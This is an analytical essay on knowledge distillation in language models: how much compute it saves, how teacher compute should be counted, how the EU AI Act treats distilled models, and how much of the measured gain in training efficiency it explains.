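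That advantage may not carry over to current language models. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) trained students with 123 million and 735 million parameters from a teacher with 3.4 billion, on up to 168 billion tokens. Students trained to match the teacher's internal layers as well as its predictions did no better than students trained to match only its predictions.

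Distillation seems to help more when text is scarce. In the 2024 comparison at equal compute, the teacher helped more when the models had to train on the same text repeatedly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats distillation as a way to use compute to get more from a fixed collection of text. Google likewise used a teacher for Gemma 2 to imitate the effect of training on more tokens than were available. A developer with plenty of good text and little compute has less to gain from distillation.

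### A scaling law for students

These results come from a few particular students and teachers. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, looked for a general rule. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens from C4, varying the student, the teacher and the amount of training for each. Their equation for the student's loss, with some constants renamed, is

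L_S = L_T + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−kf)

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The other letters are positive constants, which the researchers fitted to their experiments. The equation predicts losses to within about 1%.

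In the equation, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A small teacher trained for a long time is therefore as good as a large one trained briefly if both reach the same loss.

The expression in brackets resembles Hoffmann's scaling law. It shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens, so a student that is large enough and trained on enough tokens reaches its teacher's loss. Taken literally, the equation implies that a student can never beat its teacher, but in some of the experiments a student did.

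With a modest number of training tokens, a student with a good teacher reached a lower loss than the same model trained on text alone. The best distillation recipes tested were about three times as efficient in data and compute as ordinary training, close to the 2.5× implied by Google's perplexities. This excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student and counts that compute, ordinary training gives the better model.

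Distillation's advantage shrank with more tokens or compute, and ordinary training always caught up given enough of either. The three-word example suggests why. The teacher helps mainly by removing the noise in individual tokens, but that noise averages out with enough text. The student also learns to copy the teacher's errors, which more text doesn't remove. Ordinary training can approach the best loss possible for a model of that size, whereas distillation can do so only with an ideally chosen teacher.

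The crossover comes later for larger students. A small model soon learns most of what it can, with or without a teacher, while a larger one can benefit from a teacher for longer. The compute saved therefore depends on when training stops.

This makes the Gemma 2 result harder to generalise. Google's comparison stopped at 500 billion tokens, but the released 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the scaling law, the teacher's advantage should have been smaller at that point. Google didn't train a version without a teacher on 2 trillion tokens, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the advantage remained.

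**A stronger teacher can produce a worse student.** A better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term of the equation. But both parts of M grow as L_T falls, which increases the second term. If the student is large and well trained, the bracket is small, so the first term falls by more than the second rises. If the student is weak, the second term eventually rises by more than the first falls, and the student's loss goes up. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

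Consistent with that account, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities grew in every case as teachers improved. A strong teacher makes fine distinctions that a weak student can't reproduce, and training to match them makes the student worse at predicting text. A student can fall behind because it is small, but a large student that trains on few tokens can too. The best model available is therefore not always the best teacher for a given student, though larger students can make use of better teachers.

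The law may not hold for other uses of a teacher. It describes prediction loss in pre-training on filtered web text, while much of the recent improvement in small models is in reasoning, which developers mostly teach after pre-training.

### Teaching small models to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. It needs no teacher model, but the model being trained has to generate many long attempts, and each may receive only one reward. In distillation, a teacher model can give feedback on every token. Two Chinese companies have compared the two methods on the same starting model.

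For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger R1 model. Most of these examples were reasoning traces.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar comparison between two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teachers' responses. One copy then went through reinforcement learning and the other through on-policy distillation.

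| Test | DeepSeek, 32B: reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, 32B: distillation | Qwen3, 8B: reinforcement learning | Qwen3, 8B: on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
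| GPU-hours for this stage | – | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

The distilled copy did better on every test in both studies. Some of the gaps are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the 6.8-point gap in the Qwen3 comparison is about two questions. DeepSeek's gap on the same test is nearly eight questions, which is hard to explain by chance. But DeepSeek tried only one recipe for reinforcement learning on the small model, and a longer or better run might have narrowed the gap.

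The clearest evidence of a compute saving comes from Qwen3, where on-policy distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. But both methods started from a model that had already learned from teachers, so the result doesn't show how much compute distillation saves over training without a teacher.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* also gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. The difference is one problem out of 30, but the results are what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation taught it to solve some new ones.

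The tenfold saving applies only to the last stage of training. Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model by the 6ND rule. Even if every GPU ran continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would add 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Replacing reinforcement learning with distillation therefore saved less than 4% of the model's total training compute.

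But this stage changed the model's abilities far more than the compute it used would suggest. The 8B model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 beforehand. Another 1,800 GPU-hours of training with a teacher, which added well under 1% to total compute, raised the score to 74.4. In a study that compares models by training compute, the whole gain would look like software progress. To convert it into a compute efficiency gain, we would need to know how much extra pre-training gives the same score, and pre-training alone might never reach that score at a realistic scale.

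More recent research hasn't settled how much compute distillation saves. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares training objectives at equal KL divergence rather than equal compute, because some objectives change the model faster than others with the same compute. That is a sensible way to study how student models learn, but it doesn't show which method uses the least compute.

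### Beyond what the teacher taught

A student that matches its teacher on one test may be much weaker elsewhere. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

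But the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, when tested automatically on MMLU, on factual questions and on coding. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and non-expert raters often missed their errors.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. When the same team trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the factual test, accuracy rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. A small dataset was enough to transfer ChatGPT's ability at a particular task, but not its general abilities.

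Broad imitation failed partly because the team's imitation data was about a thousandth of the size of the pre-training data. Gudibande and colleagues argued that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied dataset. Developers now distil on that scale. Gemma 2's small models learned from a teacher model's probabilities throughout pre-training, on trillions of tokens of varied text, so the 2023 result is weak evidence about them.

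It is better evidence about students that learn from a teacher only at the end of training. Newer tests show a similar unevenness. In the Qwen3 comparison, on-policy distillation removed 43% of the model's errors on AIME 2024, but only 14% of its errors on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU (the score rose from 86.4 to 88.3). *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the same imbalance for distillation during mid-training, a stage between the main pre-training run and the final fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that a student can apply a method of reasoning to many problems, but has to learn each fact separately and have room to store it.

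The result also depends on what the teacher provides. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* trained its half-size model for one specialised task and tracked its general knowledge with MMLU. Training only on the teacher's probabilities for the answer reduced general knowledge, and more task data reduced it further. Adding the teacher's reasoning traces restored some of the knowledge lost in pruning. The paper suggests this is because a trace contains more of the teacher's general behaviour than the answer alone.

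A teacher's probabilities can sometimes teach a student about things missing from its training examples. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits using examples that included no 3s. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A student trained only on a commercial model's text doesn't receive these probabilities.

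How much compute distillation saves depends on the test as well as the teacher model. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled for reasoning may match a much larger model in competition mathematics but answer far fewer factual questions correctly. Its measured gain in compute efficiency will therefore be larger on a capability index that gives a lot of weight to mathematics and coding than on one that gives more weight to factual knowledge.

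## Should the teacher's compute be counted?

The measured compute saving from distillation depends on whether researchers count the teacher's compute. The same student can look ten times as efficient as a model trained without a teacher if they exclude it, but less than half as efficient if they include it.

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (Somala, Ho and Krier, Epoch AI, 2025) lists three sources of compute behind a distilled model: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's calculation of the logits that the student learns from. There is no agreed way to add these up, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats which activities to count as an open question because the field has no standard method.

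### Four accounting rules

Suppose a student with N_S parameters trains on D_S tokens, and its teacher, with N_T parameters, trained on D_T tokens. If the teacher computes probabilities for every token of the student's training text, the total compute is

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to score the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The weights a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's compute to count. Busbridge and colleagues use a formula of this kind to compare distillation with ordinary training.

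The student-only rule counts none of the teacher's compute (a = 0, b = 0). The student-plus-outputs rule counts the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it (a = 1, b = 0), which makes sense if the teacher already exists. The whole-teacher rule counts both (a = 1, b = 1). Busbridge and colleagues call this the worst case, in which a developer trains a teacher and distils it into a single student. The shared-teacher rule counts only a fraction of the training compute (b between 0 and 1), because a teacher may train many students and also serve customers.

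### What it costs to score every token

The teacher's weights don't change during distillation, so it needs only a forward pass, while the student also needs a backward pass. Dividing the second term of the formula by the first gives

cost of scoring / cost of training the student = (2 × N_T × D_S) / (6 × N_S × D_S) = N_T / (3 × N_S)

A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute, and one thirty times its size adds ten times the student's own training. The number of tokens cancels out, so training for longer doesn't dilute the cost. (If the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, N_T is the number of parameters it uses for each token, which can be much smaller than the total.)

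If distillation gives a gain of G under the student-only rule, counting the teacher's scoring reduces it to G / (1 + N_T / (3 × N_S)), where N_T and N_S are the teacher's and student's parameter counts. With a teacher ten times the student's size, G has to exceed 4.3 before distillation saves any compute. Google's 400-million-parameter Gemma 2 student had a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student-only gain of roughly 2.5×. Counting the scoring reduces that gain to about 0.4×, which means distillation took more than twice as much compute as ordinary training.

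### One student, four answers

A hypothetical teacher has 200 billion parameters and was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, a developer without a teacher would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the student's capability.

The teacher is 20 times the student's size, so scoring the text takes 20/3, or about 6.7, times as much compute as training the student. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

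| Rule | Student's training | Teacher's scoring | Teacher's training | Total | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 | 10× |
| Student plus outputs | 1.0 | 6.7 | – | 7.7 | 1.3× |
| Whole teacher | 1.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 27.7 | 0.4× |
| Shared teacher, one-tenth share | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 1.0× |

With the scoring included, distillation neither saves nor adds compute if about 12% of the teacher's training compute is counted toward the student. The teacher would therefore need about nine equally important uses before distillation saved compute overall.

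The assumed tenfold saving is high for this kind of distillation, since the best recipes Busbridge's team tested saved only about 3×. With a 3× saving, counting the scoring alone would reduce the gain in this example to 0.4×.

A developer can reduce the teacher compute per student by using a smaller teacher or reusing the teacher's scores. If ten students trained on the same text, the teacher would need to score it only once. Counting a tenth of the scoring and a tenth of the teacher's training toward each student raises the gain in the example to 2.7×. But the developer would have to store the scores, which for 16.7 trillion tokens is practical only if it keeps just those of the most likely tokens at each position.

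### Text is much cheaper

The teacher uses far less compute if it writes some of the student's training text instead of scoring all of it. Sampling 100 billion tokens from the same teacher takes 2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% of the student's training compute. If the student still reached the same capability, the gain under the student-plus-outputs rule would be 9.6×, barely below the student-only figure.

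Generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as scoring one. The sampled text takes less compute because it has far fewer tokens, 100 billion instead of 16.7 trillion. The difference in chip-hours is usually smaller than the difference in FLOP, since chips tend to run further below their top speed when a model generates one token at a time.

Developers also discard much of the text a teacher generates. If they keep one sample in ten, getting 100 billion usable tokens takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the gain falls to about 7×. Microsoft's phi-4 is a small model known for its heavy use of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data, with GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and considers this a relatively extreme case. Leaving out text generation will therefore rarely distort a compute estimate by much.

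Leaving out the teacher's training compute can still make distillation look like a gain when it is a loss. In the example with 100 billion sampled tokens, counting all of that compute reduces the gain to just under 0.5×, and anything below 1× is a loss. But distillation breaks even there if 45% of the teacher's training is attributed to it, so it would be worthwhile if the teacher had three equally important uses and each counted a third.

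### Choosing a rule

A follower wants to reach a capability that someone else already has, as cheaply as possible. The follower can leave out the teacher's training compute because another developer has already done that training. If the teacher's outputs are in a public dataset, the follower needs only the student's compute, so the student-only rule is correct. If the follower has to download a teacher and run it, the compute used to generate the outputs counts too, so the student-plus-outputs rule is correct. Someone who buys text from a commercial model needs only the student's compute but also has to pay the seller. These are the relevant requirements for Scher's concern about people with limited means obtaining dangerous capabilities, but they apply only while a suitable teacher is available.

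A developer planning its own compute budget should count all of the teacher's training compute if it would train the large model only to produce one small one. If the teacher is already in use, its training compute has already been spent. The developer should then compare the compute needed to score data with the teacher and train the next student with the compute needed to train that student without a teacher.

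Some teacher models have few uses besides training students. *GPAI Consultation*, a response by the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe to a 2025 European Commission consultation, describes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that exists specifically to train smaller ones. If that description is right, all of Behemoth's training compute should be counted toward its students, though it can be divided among them.

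For society as a whole, it is sensible to count every operation once. One teacher and ten students like those in the example would take about 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the scoring, compared with 10²⁶ FLOP for ten equally capable models trained without a teacher. Adding up ten totals that each include the teacher's full training would count that training ten times and give 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The shared-teacher rule avoids double counting, but there is no single correct way to divide the teacher's training compute. Suppose the teacher also processes 10¹⁵ tokens for paying customers. Dividing the compute in proportion to tokens processed assigns 1.6% to the student and gives a gain of 1.25×. Dividing it equally between two products, the teacher and the student, assigns half to the student and gives 0.6×. Both methods are defensible, so a shared-teacher figure means little unless the assumed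 share is stated.

Even a rule that counts all of the teacher's compute leaves open how far back to go. The teacher may have had a teacher of its own, or learned from web pages that an older model filtered. A complete count would include part of those earlier models' training compute too, but outsiders rarely have the information to trace it.

### What the database counts

Epoch AI's database, which supplies the compute figures for much of the research on software progress, follows the student-only rule. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute and excludes other uses, such as generating synthetic data. The database would list the student in the example at 10²⁴ FLOP whether or not it had a teacher.

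A database can reasonably leave out the teacher's compute, because outsiders can often estimate a model's size and the length of its training run but rarely know how many tokens a teacher scored, or even which model the teacher was. But a trend fitted to these figures then measures how quickly the compute requirement falls for a developer who can learn from an existing teacher without counting its compute, unless researchers first remove distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did.

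### What the European Union counts

Regulators need an accounting rule too, because some laws use training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

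The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex gives examples:

| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
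|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model (the teacher) used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | No |
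| Evaluations and exploratory research | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

This comes closest to the student-plus-outputs rule, but the annex doesn't mention a teacher's scoring of ordinary text. The general rule seems to cover such scoring, since the scores contribute directly to the student's capabilities, but a provider could argue that scores aren't synthetic data.

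In the worked example, the student's total is 10²⁴ FLOP without the scoring and 7.7 × 10²⁴ with it, both below the threshold. An equally capable model trained without a teacher would be right at the threshold. If the teacher had 300 billion parameters instead of 200 billion, the scoring alone would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the student's legal status would depend on whether scoring counts. The student-only and whole-teacher totals differ nearly 28-fold, far more than the 30% error the European Commission allows in providers' estimates.

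The treatment of inherited weights is also odd. A developer who trains a student from random weights can leave out the teacher's training compute, but one who prunes the teacher and trains what remains apparently has to include it, because the student starts from existing weights. Two students made from the same teacher could therefore have similar abilities but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

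It is also unclear when a student counts as a separate model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the law firm DLA Piper concludes that smaller versions of a large model inherit its status as a general-purpose model, because the original model's compute counts as well. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, which exempts the training of parent models. Both could be right if a company's own student is a version of its teacher and a student made by another company is a new model, but the guidelines don't make this distinction explicit.

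The rules are looser for companies that modify another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Sampling 100 billion tokens from the example's teacher and training the model on them once would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, so a company could distil a lot of ability into the model and stay far below the limit.

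### Would a complete count work better?

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would close some of these gaps, but it would make compute a worse guide to capability. The student's total would always exceed the compute used to train its teacher, so every student would rank as more advanced than its teacher under a compute threshold. In the example, the teacher would count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its much smaller student as 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

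Somala, Ho and Krier object more generally to adding up compute because an operation used for one kind of training can improve a model far more than an operation used for another. For example, o1 was probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training. Epoch AI thinks this training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. Counting every operation equally would miss this difference, even with perfect records.

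The threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would exclude large models that are no longer near the frontier, but would also make it easier for a capable distilled model to stay below it.

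Somala and his co-authors still think compute is useful as a first filter. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. They suggest combining compute with direct tests of what models can do. EU law already allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much of its teacher's compute is counted.

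## How much of the measured training gain comes from distillation?

For small, efficient models released up to mid-2025, distillation probably accounts for between a fifth and four-fifths of the measured gain in compute efficiency. Nobody has measured the share directly, so this range is inferred from a few comparisons.

The shares here are on a logarithmic scale, so if distillation accounts for a factor of 10 in a 100-fold fall, its share is half (ln 10 / ln 100).

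### With and without distilled models

The most direct test is to estimate the rate of progress with and without distilled models in the data. Ho and colleagues did this in their Rosetta Stone paper. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year without distilled models and about fivefold with them.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Annual saving without distilled models | Annual saving with distilled models |
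|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (2×–10×) | 5× (3×–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 4× (1×–10×) | 3× (2×–7×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× (7×–50×) | 20× (8×–40×) |
| Qwen 2.5 | – | 8× (4×–20×) |
| Average slope | 6× | 5× |

Adding distilled models didn't raise the rate, as it should have if distillation were behind much of the trend. Scher, in his analysis for MIRI, considers the two results similar. That seems right, since the gap between 5× and 6× is far smaller than the error in either. With distilled models included, Ho's team estimates that capability at fixed compute rises by 0.3 units a year. Given rounding alone, this could correspond to a compute saving of anywhere from 4.7× to 8.6× a year.

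The test is weaker evidence about catch-up progress than it seems. Both averages track the models that were the most capable in the world at release. Distilled models are mostly smaller, cheaper versions of those models, so they rarely set capability records, and including them barely changes the average.

The best evidence that distillation contributes little to the trend is Ho and colleagues' analysis of the models that got the most capability out of their compute at each date. Distilled models should look especially efficient in this analysis, because their compute totals leave out the teacher's compute. Yet including them raised the annual compute saving only from 8× to 9× with the LLaMA slope, and didn't change it with the Llama 2 slope (4×) or the Llama 3.1 slope (30×).

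Estimating distillation's share of the gain depends on knowing which models were distilled, and developers often don't say. Ho's team thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, which would mean that o3 is wrongly counted among the undistilled frontier models. They also think many models from the year before their paper used synthetic data, in amounts that outsiders can't determine.

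Even if developers fully disclosed how they train their models, it would still be unclear what counts as distillation. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques from recent Chinese models, including using a language model to rephrase text about mathematics and general knowledge. A model trained on such text learns partly from another model's output, but few people would call it distilled.

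When researchers can't identify most distilled models, the estimates with and without the known ones will be similar, regardless of how much distillation contributed. Suppose every efficient model from 2025 was distilled, none from 2023 was, and researchers could identify a quarter of the distilled models. Removing that quarter would leave the trend almost unchanged, even if distillation had caused most of it.

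### The dispute over exclusion

Scher calls it unprincipled to exclude distilled models when measuring catch-up progress, because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. An existing model can write training data, supply probabilities as training targets, or even do some of the research and engineering. Excluding distilled models from a forecast of when a smaller developer could match today's frontier ignores one of the main ways that developer would catch up.

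Scher accepts that this depends on access, and mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If leading developers restricted their models more tightly, followers would have worse teacher models, and a rate measured when teachers were easy to get would overstate their progress.

Ho and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run. Excluding distilled models makes sense for that purpose, because a teacher brings in compute from outside that run. It also makes sense for predicting how much a developer with no stronger model to learn from could gain from better algorithms.

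Scher is therefore right about catch-up forecasts and Ho's team about isolating algorithms. Distillation's share is the difference between their two rates, so estimating it requires both.

Some of the disagreement is about how to classify the gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts distillation as a data-related improvement, separate from algorithmic efficiency. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), wants forecasters to treat data as a third driver of AI progress, alongside compute and algorithms, but admits offering no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes".

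A commenter on the first essay would instead count synthetic data as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from games against itself. But AlphaGo Zero had no stronger model to learn from, and it generated those games as part of its own training. For measuring compute savings, whether the total leaves out another model's compute matters more than whether synthetic data is called algorithmic progress.

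### A 50-fold fall that ends with a pruned model

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that the least training compute a major developer needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. The earlier model is Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%, and the later one is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0%.

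*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia derived Minitron 4B by pruning and distillation from Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters. Nvidia retrained the pruned model, which has 4.19 billion parameters, on 94 billion tokens. The 6ND rule puts that retraining at 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 10^21.4. The published compute figure therefore covers only the retraining and excludes the compute used to train Nemotron-4 15B.

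The parent model, Nemotron-4 15B, took about 300 times as much compute. Nvidia trained it on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report*). The report's figures for the number of chips, the training time and the share of peak speed give the same total.

| Compute counted for Minitron 4B | Total FLOP | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
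|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 53× less |
| Retraining and the parent's scoring of the text | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24× less |
| Retraining, scoring and all of the parent's training | 7.5 × 10²³ | 6× more |

Minitron used one-fiftieth as much training compute as Flan-UL2 if we exclude the training of its parent model, and six times as much if we include all of it. The two models' totals are equal if we count 16% of the parent's training compute, which would be Minitron's share if the parent had about six equally important uses.

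The table still omits some smaller amounts of compute. Nvidia tried 18 candidate designs for the 4-billion-parameter model, training each on 1.8 billion tokens. That took about a third as much compute as the final retraining, not counting the teacher's compute. Muralidharan and colleagues also recommend pruning in two steps, first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion. If Nvidia made the released model this way and used 94 billion tokens for each step, the 24-fold saving in the second row drops to about tenfold.

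Mertens and colleagues treat inherited weights inconsistently in their regression data. They assign a fine-tuned copy of another developer's model the number of tokens used to train the original. A fine-tuned copy of Nemotron-4 15B would therefore count as roughly 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while a pruned copy counts as 2.4 × 10²¹.

Nvidia makes a more modest claim about the compute needed to produce a family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Training all three from scratch takes 1.8× as much compute as training the largest and pruning it to get the others. The comparison counts the largest model's training but not its scoring, which would barely change the result. A company that wanted only the smallest model would use less compute by training it from scratch.

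### How much the parent contributed

None of this gives distillation's share of the 50-fold fall, because other methods also improved between the two models. Nvidia's experiments with different ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model help to separate the two:

| Training method | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| From random weights | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
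| Pruned from 15B, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from 8B, distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

On HellaSwag, nearly all of the improvement came from the inherited weights. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, pruning without distillation did not raise the score, but the two together raised it by 13 points.

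Nvidia describes every row except the 400-billion-token run as using equal compute. By the 6ND rule, though, training on 100 billion tokens with the 15-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.5 times as much compute as training on 150 billion tokens without it. But the 400-billion-token run still scored barely above chance, even though it used 1.8 times as much compute as distillation from that teacher, counting the compute needed to run the teacher.

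Nvidia would therefore probably have missed the 15% threshold with Minitron's budget and no parent model. Other small models in Nvidia's comparison give a rough idea of how much compute it would have needed without one. Minitron 4B scores 58.6% on MMLU, compared with 53.5% for MiniCPM (about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP), 57.5% for Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.3 × 10²² FLOP) and 56.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2 1.5B (6.3 × 10²² FLOP).

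These three used 2 to 7 times less compute than Flan-UL2, but 8 to 27 times more than Minitron. If they represent what was possible without a parent model, the parent's share of the 53-fold fall in compute is between 51% and 83%. The true share may be higher, because all three score slightly below Minitron. Microsoft's Phi models also rely heavily on synthetic data, so some of the progress credited to other methods may also come from teacher models.

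The parent model's contribution would be smaller if progress were measured on grade-school mathematics problems. Minitron 4B scores 24% on them and Phi-2 scores 55%, so nobody using that test would have picked Minitron as the efficient model.

In the regression, much of the parent model's contribution is counted as Nvidia's "secret sauce". The published coefficients give Nvidia a tenfold efficiency advantage over Google and a 62-fold advantage over small developers, the largest of any company. Some of this may be expertise, but omitting the parent model would raise Nvidia's coefficient in exactly the same way, and the tenfold advantage over Google is within the 8- to 27-fold range from the comparison with other small models.

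Nemotron-H 4B has the same problem as Minitron 4B. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports that Nvidia pruned it from an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper lists 0.38 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 15 trillion for its parent, so by the 6ND rule the parent took about 80 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues also report an 8,000-fold fall when they include small developers. Their paper doesn't name the model at the end of that fall, so that model needs the same check.

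### Two Qwen models

Scher checks his results by comparing two Alibaba models, the newer of which scores higher with an eleventh of the training compute. The older model, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3.3 billion of its parameters for each token. After adding 10% for post-training, Scher estimates 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older model and 7.8 × 10²³ for the newer one.

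According to its technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba also trained the newer model to reason after pre-training by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, in the same way as the 8-billion-parameter model for which distillation beat reinforcement learning. But this can't explain the elevenfold saving, because the newer model had already caught up before that distillation. Scher also compared the two base models, meaning the versions from before post-training, and found them very close in capability.

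Those teachers helped it outperform Qwen2.5-72B. It is unclear how much compute that lead is equivalent to, because nobody knows how much larger Qwen2.5-72B would have to be to match it. If reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimates for early reasoning models, the total gain would be about 110-fold, and post-training would account for just under half of it on a log scale. Post-training's share would also include the benefit of writing for longer before answering, which doesn't require a teacher.

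Pre-training is harder to assess because it also used text generated by an older generation of models. Alibaba reports using Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised for mathematics and code, to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Some of the elevenfold saving at the base-model stage could come from this text.

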